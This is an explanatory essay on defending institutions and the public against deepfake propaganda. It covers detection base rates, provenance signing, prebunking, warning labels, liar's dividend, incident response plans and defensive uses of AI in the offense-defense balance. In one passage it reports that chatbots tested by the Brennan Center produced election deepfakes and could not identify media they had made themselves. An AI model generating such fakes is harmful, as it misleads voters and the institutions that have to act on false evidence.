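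## How can institutions and the public withstand deepfake propaganda?

On 3 December 2025 a 3.3-magnitude earthquake shook north-west England. A fake picture, apparently made with an AI image generator, soon spread on social media, showing part of the Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster collapsed. Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway tracks, learned of the picture at about 12.30 a.m. and stopped trains over the bridge while staff inspected it. They found no damage, and the line fully reopened at around 2 a.m., according to Luck, reporting for the radio station LBC. The hoax delayed 32 passenger and freight trains.

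Network Rail did not need a special procedure for AI images. Lord Hendy, the rail minister, told Parliament that it had treated the picture like any other unconfirmed report, such as a call from a member of the public (Parallel Parliament, *Railways*, 2025). Staff slow or stop trains and inspect the site, while checking the report against information from drivers, cameras and sensors on the structure.

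Stopping trains seems the right response even if the picture is very unlikely to be genuine, because an hour and a half of delay does far less harm than a train on a broken bridge. But it also means that anyone with an image generator can stop trains. Network Rail can shorten such delays by checking faster. A camera that showed an intact bridge within ten minutes would have prevented most of this one.

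On 2 March 2022, a week after Russia's full-scale invasion began, a Ukrainian government communications centre warned on Facebook that a video might appear in which President Volodymyr Zelensky announced a surrender. It said the video would be made with machine learning, according to The Decoder. Military intelligence issued a similar warning, Balachuk (2022) reported in *Intelligence* the next day. Two weeks later, on 16 March, such a video appeared on a Ukrainian television station's website, apparently after a hack. Zelensky soon replied with a short smartphone video on his official channels.

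The fake failed, but it is hard to say how much the warning contributed. Hendrix (2022), in *Purported Deepfake of Ukrainian President Zelensky Aired on Television Station Website*, called the video crude and noted problems with its sound. John Scott-Railton, a researcher at the Citizen Lab in Toronto, told Fortune (2022) that it wasn't convincing and that Zelensky could respond quickly. A convincing fake released when Zelensky could not get online would have been much harder to counter.

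The Lancaster picture did damage by reaching one organisation that had to act on it, whereas the surrender video needed to persuade thousands of soldiers and civilians. Both routes matter, but view counts are a poor guide to the first kind of harm. *What’s the harm?*, a study by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact and the University of Westminster, examined 112 AI fakes that circulated between January 2025 and March 2026 and rated 46 of them as capable of causing specific real-world harm. More than half of the fakes with over a million views had little such potential. A fake video of an MP defecting to another party had far fewer views but came up at Prime Minister's Questions.

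### The Russian videos of October 2026

In the best-documented case of 2026, during the US midterm elections, a new X account with few followers posted two videos on 20 October that made a baseless accusation against a Democratic Senate candidate. KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) describes how the videos spread. Fifteen accounts that a researcher identified as bots shared the post immediately. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos, and other accounts then pasted those posts into replies to politicians and journalists. One video had about 857,000 views within 24 hours.

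Several research groups attributed the videos to Storm-1516, a Russian operation. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who has tracked it for years, said it typically films real actors and uses AI to swap their faces. By late on 21 October, X had suspended the original account and one of the three large accounts, and the other two had removed their posts.

That did not remove the videos from circulation, and copies were still online on 27 October, some with hundreds of shares. MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), an Associated Press report, names two targeted candidates, James Talarico in Texas and Sherrod Brown in Ohio. The Ohio video used the name and photograph of a former Brown intern, who said the claims it attributed to her were completely made up.

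Nobody has shown that the videos changed votes. A view may last two seconds, and some of the viewers were presumably journalists and researchers. Linvill doubts that such material persuades many people, and thinks it mostly reinforces what they already believe. The fake hardly spread for about the first 12 hours. Warning the candidate during that time could have got a denial to journalists before the large accounts began sharing the fake.

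The US government was not well placed to give one. The federal cybersecurity agency CISA, which publicly identified Russian fakes in earlier elections, did not respond to the Associated Press. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that cooperation among the federal government, the states and industry had weakened before the vote, much as players in RAND's influence-campaign games had feared.

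### Can people or software spot a fake?

People are barely better than chance at telling deepfakes from real material. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) pooled 36 studies of still images of faces, with 13,197 participants, and found an average accuracy of 56.1%, where guessing would give 50%. An earlier and broader meta-analysis, *As good as chance*, covered 56 papers and 86,155 participants. It found accuracies of 57% for video, 62% for audio and 53% for images, none of them reliably above chance.

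People mistake fake faces for real ones more often than the reverse, so they tend to trust what they see. Help improves accuracy a little, to 62.2% in the experiments that tried to improve detection of faces and to about 65% in the broader analysis, where aids included training with feedback and AI support.

Detection software does much better in the laboratory, but much of the advantage disappears on material from social media. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) summarises the evidence. The best-known test, Deepfake-Eval-2024, used deepfakes shared online during 2024. Open-source detectors lost about half of their AUC, a score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing, so a detector that had scored close to 1 now performed about as well as guessing. Commercial detectors did better, but none reached 90% accuracy. In another test, simple changes to image quality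 defeated most open-source detectors.

The material in that test is two years old, and both generators and detectors have changed since, but the newer evidence is no more encouraging. According to *VendorBench-100* (2026), a comparison of image detectors, research on whether laboratory accuracy carries over to real-world use has been consistently discouraging. OECD's *AI-Generated Political Deepfakes Spread Misinformation Ahead of Brazil's Election* (2026) reports that researchers found at least 40 viral political fakes in Brazil between February and June 2026, and that detection tools often missed them. Chatbots are a poor substitute for these tools. In *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, Ahmed (2026) reports that most chatbots tested by the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, could not identify AI-generated media even when they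 had made it themselves.

Even a good detector has trouble when fakes are rare. Suppose a platform checks a million clips, of which 1,000 are fake, with a detector that is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It flags 950 of the fakes and misses 50. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 999,000 genuine clips, which is 49,950. So:

Share of flagged clips that are fake = 950 ÷ (950 + 49,950) = 1.9%

More than 98 in every 100 alarms are false. An analyst who spent two minutes on each flagged clip would need nearly 1,700 hours to review them all. There are two main ways to reduce the share of false alarms.

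| What the platform checks | Fakes | Detector's accuracy | Fakes flagged | Genuine clips flagged | Share of flags that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 clips | 1,000 | 95% | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| 1,000,000 clips | 1,000 | 99.9% | 999 | 999 | 50% |
| 10,000 clips that users have reported | 500 | 95% | 475 | 475 | 50% |

The second row requires a far better detector than any found in tests on real-world material. The third requires only a sensible choice of what to check, although it misses fakes that nobody has reported. A platform could also flag a clip only when two detectors agree. If their errors were independent, this would flag only about 2,500 genuine clips and still catch about 900 of the fakes. But detectors trained on similar data probably share many errors, as language models do.

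Britain's Electoral Commission narrowed the search this way in a pilot around the elections of 7 May 2026. Software looked for possible deepfakes, and a human analyst reviewed each one before the Commission took any action (Electoral Commission, 2026). The Commission cannot remove content itself, but it can ask platforms to do so. *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours* (Ball, 2026) reports that it now wants to tell candidates about significant deepfakes within three hours of their appearance. That is well within the 12 hours that passed before the Russian videos began to spread widely. But a fake may have almost no audience at three hours, so the software would have to pick it out from a very large number of equally obscure clips.

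Detection can therefore help analysts decide what to look at, but it is a weak basis for automatic removal or a law. In December 2026, British ministers rejected a ban on deepfakes of politicians, partly because there is no failsafe way to tell whether AI has made something (Mortimer, 2026, *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians*).

### Proving where something came from

Provenance approaches the problem from the other side, by letting honest publishers prove that material is theirs. The main technical standard comes from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, and users see it under the name Content Credentials. It works roughly as follows:

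1. A camera or editing program calculates a hash of the picture, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters even one pixel.
2. It writes the hash into a record, along with details such as the device, the time and any edits, and signs the record with a private key, a secret number that only the signer holds.
3. A viewer's software recalculates the hash from the picture and uses the signer's public key to check the signature. A certificate links that key to a named organisation, such as a broadcaster.

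The two hashes won't match if somebody has altered the picture, and a forged record will fail the signature check. Each program that edits the picture can add its own signed entry to the record, so a newspaper editor can see that an agency only cropped a photograph.

The main weakness of provenance records is that they can be lost between publisher and viewer. The record is usually stored as metadata, which is information kept in the file alongside the picture. Many platforms strip metadata when they compress an upload, and taking a screenshot doesn't copy it. A missing record therefore doesn't prove that a picture is fake, because most genuine pictures don't have one either.

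A watermark, such as Google's SynthID, survives copying better because it is a faint pattern in the image or sound itself. Full Fact found watermarks in 36 of its 112 fakes, where they were the strongest evidence of origin, but found none in the other 76. Anyone who wants to deceive can use a generator that doesn't add a watermark, such as an open-weight model with that step removed.

A valid signature shows only who signed the material and that nobody has changed it since. It does not show that the content is true or that the person spreading it is honest. In Cyprus, an operation spread authentic footage through a fake person. EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation, explains that the public argued about whether the video was a deepfake, while the clearest confirmed use of AI was to invent the person who shared it.

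Provenance is more useful for confirming an institution's own statements than for exposing other people's fakes. If a government always signs the president's addresses, a newsroom can check within seconds whether a new one is official. The government has to sign every address, because if one genuine address went out unsigned, journalists would learn to ignore missing signatures. Network Rail cannot use a signature to tell whether a stranger's photograph of a bridge is real.

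### Warning people in advance

Ukraine's warning was a form of prebunking aimed at one claim. Researchers have mostly tested a broader form, which teaches people to recognise manipulation techniques such as scapegoating or false choices. They hope that showing people a weak example and explaining it will prepare them for real manipulation, as a vaccine prepares the body for infection.

Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, tested psychological inoculation outside the laboratory by running short animated videos as advertisements on YouTube. Within a day, they asked some viewers to identify the manipulation technique in one made-up headline, and asked the same of a comparison group who had not seen the videos. Across 22,632 answers, the videos improved recognition by about 5% on average. The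 effect is small, but advertisements are cheap and can reach millions of people.

A later field experiment on Instagram by van der Linden and colleagues found a much larger effect. People who had seen a 19-second video about emotional manipulation were 21 percentage points better at spotting it in a headline, and some benefit remained five months later. But only about 800 of the roughly 375,000 users answered the quiz, and they may not resemble those who didn't.

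The effects of training people to resist misinformation generally fade. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 people. Text and video messages could still work after a month, while the effect of games faded sooner. Reminders helped, mainly by refreshing people's memory of the lesson. An election authority should therefore run its campaign in the last few weeks before the vote and repeat it, rather than rely on a lesson from the previous year.

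Media literacy programmes teach more general habits, such as checking who published a story. *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news in the United States and India* (Guess, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) tested a short list of tips that Facebook had shown its users. The tips widened the gap between how accurate people rated mainstream and false headlines by 26.5% in the United States and by 17.5% among highly educated Indians. The researchers found no effect in a largely rural part of northern India. In the United States, the benefit was smaller but still present several weeks later.

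These experiments measured how people judged headlines or techniques, and none tested whether prebunking stops people from believing a convincing video or acting on it. Specific warnings seem more likely to help when an opponent repeats itself. Linvill says the operation behind the October videos has used the same tactics and themes of corruption and degeneracy in half a dozen European countries within six months. A campaign could warn voters to expect a face-to-camera confession from a stranger in the last two weeks before the vote.

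### Do labels work on a known fake?

Platforms often label fakes, and the European Union's AI Act requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them. Both measures rely on viewers disregarding what they know to be false. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) tested whether viewers do so.

In the main experiment, participants watched a one-minute video in which a fictional local official, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, admitted taking a bribe. Some saw a real recording of an actor, and others saw a deepfake with the same script. Before the video, participants received no warning, a general warning that deepfakes exist, or a specific warning that this video was a deepfake. A control group saw a version in which the noise of a slot machine covered the confession. The researchers asked participants whether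 they thought the official was guilty, and why.

| Warning before the video | Judged him guilty because of the deepfake | Judged him guilty because of the real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 89.7% |
| General | 62.5% | 82.1% |
| Specific | 47.1% | 65.8% |

In the control group, only 10.4% judged him guilty because of the video. The specific warning therefore removed roughly half of the deepfake's influence. The other two experiments gave similar results. In one, which used the same official, 53% of the people who received the specific warning still relied on the deepfake. In the other, which showed a fictional vegan influencer confessing to eating meat, 56% did.

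Disbelief in the warning does not fully explain this. In the experiment with the influencer, half of the people who had been warned and agreed that the video was fake still used it to conclude that she was guilty. Participants who recognised the fake tended to cite flaws in the picture as their reason and seldom mentioned the warning. Those flaws will become harder to find as generators improve.

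Each group in the main experiment had only about 34 to 40 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The fictional setting is a bigger limitation. Participants knew nothing else about the official, whereas people would have other evidence to draw on when judging a real politician. Some participants may also have treated the confession as part of a story they had to interpret, which Clark and Lewandowsky accept they cannot rule out.

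In a larger follow-up, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 1,250 people each. The experiments used a video in which a fake witness accused a fictional politician of a hit-and-run. The warning again reduced the video's influence without removing it. In the second experiment, even warning people and telling them that the witness had convictions for fraud removed only about half of the effect.

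Spearing and colleagues plausibly suggest that people keep using the accusation after a warning because they want a complete account of what happened, and the warning removes the culprit from that account without supplying another. If this is right, a correction should say what did happen as well as what did not. "The bridge is undamaged, and here is a photograph from 1.15 this morning" should work better than "That image is AI-generated". The experiments did not test this directly.

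Labels may also work less well outside the laboratory. Participants in the follow-up saw the warning on its own for at least five seconds, while a label on a phone is small and easy to miss. A label that reads "This event did not happen" is also more informative than "made with AI", which is becoming less informative as honest uses of AI multiply. By mid-October 2026, US political campaigns had spent more than $137 million on at least 220 AI-generated advertisements, compared with less than $50,000 in the 2024 campaign, according to CBS News' *AI deepfakes pose risks to consumers, voters and others, security experts warn* (2026).

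WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes research in which deepfakes fooled people about as often as other false stories did. In an experiment that PsyPost reports, 6% of people falsely remembered an invented event after reading about it, 14% after seeing or hearing a homemade deepfake, and 25% after a better one. The effect on their political attitudes was modest. Funding only the detection of synthetic video would not address false written stories.

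### When real evidence looks fake

Once the public knows about deepfakes, a person caught on camera can claim that the recording is fake. The benefit a dishonest person gets from this doubt is called the liar's dividend.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) tested whether politicians gain support by falsely dismissing real scandals as misinformation, using five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real scandal involving a politician, and some then read a made-up statement in which the politician called the story misinformation. The false denial raised support for the politician among people who had only read about the scandal, and it worked better than an apology or silence, but it was largely ineffective among people who had seen video. It did not reduce general trust in the media.

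The reassuring result for video may be out of date. The researchers collected their data before anyone with a phone could generate convincing video, when a politician's claim that a real video was a deepfake was less plausible than it is now. Clark and Lewandowsky also found evidence against it. When they falsely told participants that the real recording was a deepfake, the share who judged the official guilty because of it fell from 89.7% to 65.8%. The warning may have worked because it seemed to come from a platform and not from the accused. An official label that wrongly calls a genuine video a deepfake could therefore help a liar more than the liar's own denial.

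In March 2026, a blurred still from a video of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, talking about the war with Iran seemed to show six fingers on one of his hands. People concluded that the video was AI-generated and that he must be dead. Fact-checkers quickly debunked the claim, but three videos failed to settle the matter (Chowdhury, 2026, *Is The Israeli PM Alive?*). A detection tool made things worse by wrongly labelling a genuine video of him in a coffee shop as AI-generated (Oman Observer, *What's real anymore?*). On 17 March he posted another video, in which he told the American ambassador that he was alive and pointed out that he had five fingers (PolitiFact, 2026).

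This case shows why another video is a poor way to convince people who no longer believe video. It was not a liar's dividend in the strict sense, because Netanyahu gained nothing from it. It is harder to dismiss evidence from independent witnesses, such as recordings by several news organisations from different angles or a public appearance with reporters present. Someone who holds an important recording should keep the original file and note who has handled it, so that an expert can examine it if anybody calls it fake.

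### Do literacy campaigns breed distrust?

A campaign that makes people suspicious of everything will reduce belief in fakes, but it will also help liars dismiss real evidence as fake. A good campaign must reduce belief in false material more than it reduces belief in true material.

Several studies suggest that many interventions against misinformation make people more sceptical of true content as well as false. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed experiments on games that teach people to spot fake news, and found that the games mostly made players more willing to call any item false, without improving their ability to tell true from false. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested fact-checks, literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland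 and Hong Kong. These reduced belief in true claims as well as false ones. Spearing and colleagues cite further research in which general warnings about synthetic media did little to help people detect it and often lowered their trust in all content.

Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding general warnings altogether, though their own figures are slightly more favourable to them. The general warning reduced reliance on the deepfake by 24 percentage points and reliance on the real video by about eight, so it may have helped people tell the two apart. With groups this small, the difference between the two effects could easily be due to chance.

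However, the low base rate of fakes strengthens their case. Suppose the general warning had these effects on every video, and that one in 1,000 is fake. For every 1,000 videos watched, it would prevent about 0.25 false beliefs and cast doubt on about 76 genuine videos. Believing one fake surrender could do more harm than doubting 76 genuine holiday clips, but the calculation still supports warning about particular threats and teaching people where to find reliable confirmation, instead of telling them to be suspicious in general.

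### What an institution should do when a fake appears

An institution can recognise a fake statement attributed to it much more easily than the public can, because it usually knows what it has said. For example, it doesn't need a detector to establish that its director never recorded a message.

Suppose that on the morning of an election, someone phones polling staff and plays a deepfake of the county's election director saying that polls will close at 5 p.m. instead of 8 p.m. They also post the recording online. Arizona's drills with deepfakes prepared officials for this kind of problem. The county's plan should cover at least four things.

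The first is a call-back rule, under which staff who receive an unusual instruction hang up and ring the director on a number from the county's own list, never one the caller supplies. A deepfake expert cited by CBS News similarly suggests using a second channel if a request seems odd. Staff should not rely on recognising a fake voice. In a test the security company Doppel described to CBS News, only 8% of people realised the caller was an AI agent. Doppel sells protection against such calls, so its test may overstate how often people are fooled, but a call-back works however convincing the voice is.

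The rule should be stricter for actions that staff cannot undo. Network Rail could restart its trains, so it was right to stop them first and verify afterwards. A polling station that sends voters home cannot get them all back, and a bank may never recover a transfer. For actions like these, staff should carry on as normal until somebody confirms the order.

The county also needs a named person to decide whether to respond in public, with a deputy for when that person is unavailable or is the subject of the fake. The decision-maker should be able to publish a correction without approval. Staying silent is sometimes better, since a denial can bring an obscure fake to a much larger audience. Full Fact's finding on reach suggests that whether the fake has reached somebody who might act on it is a better test than the number of views. If even one polling station has received the recording, the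 county should correct it at once.

Verified channels have to exist before an emergency. A county can tell voters and reporters months ahead that changes to voting hours will always appear on its website, and that no change is official until it appears there. It should also list a second channel, such as local radio, in case the website fails or is hacked. A familiar outlet is not enough by itself, since the Ukrainian surrender video appeared on a real television station's website.

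The county should issue the correction within minutes and begin with the fact people need, "Polls are open until 8 p.m." It can then add that a false recording is circulating and that the director did not make it. It should call the recording AI-generated only if it knows this, because an impressionist could have made it, and a mistake about the method would give people a reason to doubt the rest of the correction. Staff should send the same text to polling stations, candidates and journalists, and ask platforms to remove the recording, without waiting for the platforms to act. X took about a day to suspend the account behind the October videos, and with a similar delay here, the polls would close before the recording came down.

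## Why use AI against risks that AI makes worse?

Most of the defences described so far depend on people following a procedure, such as ringing back to check an order or processing claims by hand. AI can also do some of the defending. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues argue for this in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, under the name "systemic safety".

One argument is that even a well-behaved model can end up doing harm, because it runs on ordinary software, which is often insecure, and is used by institutions, which make mistakes. For example, a model might run a water-treatment plant without error, but a hacker could still take over the computer that controls the valves, or officials could panic and order the plant to shut. Making the software harder to break into or improving the officials' decisions therefore reduces the risk even if no model changes, and AI may be able to help with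 both.

The argument shows that secure software and good decisions matter, but not that AI is the best way to get them. A hospital may gain more from requiring a second proof of identity at login than from an AI system that looks for intruders. Defensive AI may also create new dangers.

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues expected AI to reduce the skill needed for hacking and to give attackers more options that take almost no effort. For defence, they proposed AI that would detect intruders, find flaws in code, write patches and predict an attacker's next step. AI systems now find and fix real flaws, although attackers also use AI.

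### Better decisions in institutions

Hendrycks and his co-authors illustrate the second branch with nuclear weapons. The weapons worked reliably, but misunderstandings and political turmoil during the Cold War still led to several close calls. The researchers suggest two kinds of AI tool for leaders in a crisis, one to forecast events and one to point out what the leaders have overlooked. They call this branch speculative.

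A forecaster gives a probability to an event in the next few months or years. A well-calibrated forecaster is one whose 70% predictions come true about 70% of the time. AI might do better than people because it can combine more information more quickly, but a more accurate forecast only helps if it changes what somebody does. Suppose a health ministry can spend £2 million on extra winter staff, which would save £20 million if a severe flu season came. In general:

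Act if probability × loss avoided > cost of acting

The ministry should hire the staff if the probability is above 10%. Correcting an estimate from 5% to 15% would therefore change the decision, but correcting it from 40% to 50% would not. An AI forecaster that scores well on average could be of little use if most of its advantage is on questions where the decision was already clear.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest testing such a tool by having it predict pivotal historical events from earlier data alone. But if a model was trained on recent text, its training data probably included how those events turned out, so forecasts of events that haven't happened yet are a better test.

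Using several AI forecasters helps less than one might hope. The three models in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* had an average error correlation of 0.77, which makes them equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters under the formula for the effective number of judges. Three human forecasters with a typical correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1. Governments that each consult a different company's model before a crisis could therefore all be wrong in the same direction. This is a reason to add an AI forecast to a human panel rather than replace the panel. However, those models are now old, and the correlation between their errors does not show how accurate they were or whether they would have helped officials make better decisions.

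The second kind of tool would supply similar past cases, base rates, options and trade-offs. For example, someone planning for a power cut in San Francisco might have benefited from being asked how many driverless cars would request human help at the same time. Advice like this is hard to score because there is no list of the questions officials should have asked.

Both kinds of tool could also make decisions worse. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues warn that people may rely too heavily on forecasts, and that badly presented ones may encourage them to take risks. For example, a general who sees a 90% chance of success may attack when he would otherwise have negotiated. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which examines what happens when AI speeds up AI research, suggests that better forecasting could help society adapt. But forecasts are little help to officials who have no time to consult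 them, and the paper also notes that rapid progress could push decision-makers into hasty measures, such as unenforceable restrictions on AI development.

### Getting the defences first

Systemic safety is one version of an older idea about the order in which technologies arrive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named it differential technological development in 2002, and *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) reproduces and discusses the passage. Bostrom thought that a technology with large commercial potential probably could not be stopped, and that a single failure of a ban on the most dangerous technologies could be fatal. But he argued that governments and funders can affect how quickly different technologies develop, and should try to slow down dangerous ones and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others. Ideally, defences would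 be in place before many independent powers could obtain the weapons they protect against.

Nielsen thinks Bostrom was too dismissive of bans. A ban can be worth having even if it doesn't stop everyone who is determined to get around it.

In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues turned the idea into a principle for research funders and regulators. Their summary, *Differential technology development: preprint on the concept*, divides technologies into four categories, which the table applies to AI-enabled hacking.

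| Category | Effect | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Causes harm, or could cause a catastrophe | An AI agent that breaks into networks unaided |
| Safety | Reduces the harm by modifying the risky technology | Training that makes the agent refuse to attack |
| Defensive | Reduces the harm without modifying the risky technology | A tool that patches the software the agent would attack |
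| Substitute | Provides similar benefits at less risk | A coding assistant that cannot operate on networks |

The principle covers both sides of the distinction that Bernardi and colleagues draw, since safety technologies are capability-modifying measures and defensive technologies are a form of adaptation. Sandbrink and colleagues offer it as one way to generate options, not as a replacement for broader governance. It works only if someone can foresee what a technology will do and influence when it arrives, and they find that this is sometimes possible. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), makes the same argument under a new name.

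The main precedent cited for using AI defensively is the development of low-emission technologies to limit climate change, which shows that deliberate support can change which technology matures first. But the parallel is imperfect, because a better tool for finding software flaws can also help people exploit them, whereas a better solar panel doesn't help anyone burn coal.

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues for speeding up technologies that favour defence, but only in ways that do not give a central authority more power. He calls this approach d/acc, usually expanded as defensive accelerationism, although the "d" also stands for decentralised, democratic and differential. One of his examples is Switzerland, whose mountains make it hard to invade and so helped it to survive with power spread among its cantons. Where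 attack is easy, he expects people to accept a strong protector who may never give up power.

Buterin applies this to four areas: physical infrastructure, biology, computers and information. People can agree on who the attacker is more easily in computer defence than in information defence. Almost everyone agrees that a thief emptying a digital wallet is an attacker, but people often disagree about who is spreading misinformation. Against misinformation, he favours tools such as Community Notes, which shows corrections on X when users from across the political spectrum approve them.

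All these proposals can work only if people can tell defensive uses of AI from offensive ones, defenders get useful AI before attackers do, and defenders use it in time.

### Can anyone tell defence from offence?

It is often unclear whether a technology is defensive or offensive. Nielsen gives the example of a shield against nuclear missiles, which the United States pursued in the 1980s. A country with such a shield may be more willing to strike first because it no longer fears retaliation. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who plans to release the disease. Some well-informed people have told Nielsen that brain–computer interfaces are obviously defensive, and others that they are obviously offensive.

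AI for finding software flaws has the same problem. Bengio and colleagues warn that developing defensive AI may also speed up offence, and they consider it an open question how to steer the balance. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues advise researchers to concentrate on techniques that are clearly defensive. That is sensible where such techniques exist. For example, a program that installs patches on a hospital's own computers is of little use to an attacker. But a patching tool first has to find the flaws, and an attacker could use that same ability.

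It may be easier to classify a particular use of AI as defensive or offensive than to classify the technology itself. A company that maintains a program can read all its code and send a corrected version to every customer, while an attacker can do neither with most commercial software. Giving the company a model that finds software flaws is therefore mainly defensive, but publishing the same model for anyone to download may not be. The defensive effect depends on controlling who has the model, and open release gives up that control.

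Policymakers need to know whether a specific tool, released to specific people, would help those people more than it helps their attackers, not whether a whole field favours attackers. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that the answer to the broader question is probably not very useful, because the aim in either case is to move the balance further towards defence.

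### A head start for defenders

Developers can give defenders a lead over attackers by giving them access to new AI tools first. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) distinguishes three approaches: promoting access, managing it and denying it by default. A developer might promote access to a tool that recognises phishing emails, let only vetted organisations use one that finds software flaws, and withhold an agent that can break into networks by itself. Critical organisations with weak security have the most to gain from access, but they may not have staff who can use the tools.

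The head start may be short, because open-weight models soon catch up and safeguards can fail. But some leads last. Nielsen points to the Dutch company ASML, which has a near-monopoly on the most advanced chip-printing machines, and thinks a rival might need more than a decade to catch up. A lead that depends on rare machinery is probably easier to keep than one that depends on software, which people can copy.

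Even a large lead in AI capability does not always protect defenders. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a very capable protein model that may still be unable to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model, because designing the agent is the easier task. A lead also stops helping when a field approaches a ceiling and the best model is hardly better than last year's. The outcome then depends on whether the capability favours attack or defence when both sides have it.

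### When both sides have more to spend

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that when attackers and defenders both increase their effort, the increase often helps attackers at first and defenders later. Powerful AI would have much the same effect as increased effort, because it lets both sides search far more code for the same money.

In their simplest model, a system has N flaws. An attacker who makes A units of effort finds A of them at random, and a defender who makes D units finds and fixes D of them. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. As long as neither side's effort exceeds N:

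Usable flaws the attacker expects to hold = A × (N − D) ÷ N

The second part, (N − D) ÷ N, is the share of flaws that remain unfixed. If both sides make the same effort on a system with 100 flaws, the results are as follows.

| Flaws each side finds | Share still unfixed | Usable flaws the attacker holds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 25 | 75% | 19 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 75 | 25% | 19 |
| 90 | 10% | 9 |
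| 100 | 0% | 0 |

At low levels of effort, the two sides rarely find the same flaws, so the attacker can use nearly all the flaws it finds. Beyond an effort level of 50, the defender has already fixed most of the flaws the attacker finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the first effect gap exploitation and the second defensive saturation.

The model also helps with an old dispute about whether looking for flaws is worth a defender's time. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers were unlikely to rediscover the flaws that defenders found, so fixing them achieved little. In the model, he is right when the defender puts in little effort. If a system has 10,000 flaws and the defender fixes 100, then 99% of what the attacker finds still works. If AI let the defender fix 9,000, only 10% would still work, and he would be wrong.

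A different calculation shows why the last few fixes matter so much. Suppose an attacker makes five random draws from 100 flaws, possibly drawing the same one twice, and needs a single unfixed flaw to get in. The attack fails only if all five draws hit fixed flaws, so:

Chance of success = 1 − (share fixed)⁵

If a defender has fixed 50 of 100 flaws, the attacker succeeds 97% of the time. That falls to 41% after 90 fixes and 5% after 99. Each fix between 50 and 90 lowers the attacker's chance by about 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with about four for each fix between 90 and 99. A defender who stops at 90 because the remaining flaws are few, and probably the hardest to find, would miss the fixes that reduce the attacker's chance most.

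*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Hendrycks co-wrote, is more pessimistic. It argues that AI often favours offence, because an attacker needs only one overlooked flaw and the defender has to fix them all. By the calculation, this is too strong when the attacker has few tries, since five draws against a system with one remaining flaw lead to a break-in only 5% of the time. The argument is much more persuasive when the attacker has many tries. With 50 draws, the chance of breaking into a system with 99 fixed flaws is 39%, almost what it was with five draws and 90 fixes. Attacking more victims also helps the attacker. Five draws against each of 1,000 separate systems, all with 99 of their 100 flaws fixed, would produce about 49 break-ins. AI makes it easier to try again and to attack more victims, so defenders have to improve just to keep their risk from rising.

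The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the contest, but programmers add them with every new version. Defenders gain in the long run only if they find flaws faster than programmers create them. The model also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that defenders do better if both sides tend to find the same flaws, and they suggest that automated tools may have this effect. The similarity of AI models, which makes them poor backups for one another, would then help defenders. If attacker and defender use similar AI models, the defender can fix in advance most of the flaws the attacker would find, but only if the defender looks first and installs the fixes.

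The pattern of offence first and defence later is not universal. It arises if a fully defended point is safe, if the defender can eventually cover every point, if gaps remain before then, and if the attack as a whole fails when it fails everywhere. Ground invasions fit fairly well, because a front has a limited length and troops can eventually fill it. Missile defence probably does not. If each missile faces one interceptor that stops it 80% of the time, then on average two missiles out of 10 get through, and 20 out of 100. When both sides spend more, more missiles hit, because interceptors cannot form a solid wall around a ship. A useful question about any new use of defensive AI is therefore whether the defender could ever cover everything.

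### Will defenders use it in time?

Defenders get the later benefit only if they invest. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes this point about organisations that lag behind in security. If the attacker adopts AI and the defender does nothing, the attacker gains, regardless of what the theory predicts for equal investment. In the table, this is the change from each side finding 10 flaws to the attacker finding 90 and the defender still finding 10, which raises the attacker's usable flaws from nine to 81.

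Defenders who are willing to use AI can also be slow to adopt it. Suppose that vetted defenders get a model nine months before attackers have something similar. A hospital needs two months to obtain access, three to buy and test the tool, and six to install it on all its machines. That takes 11 months, so for two months attackers have the capability and the hospital is not ready. A faster model shortens only the steps it performs. It cannot speed up a committee that meets once a quarter, or modernise equipment too old to accept new software.

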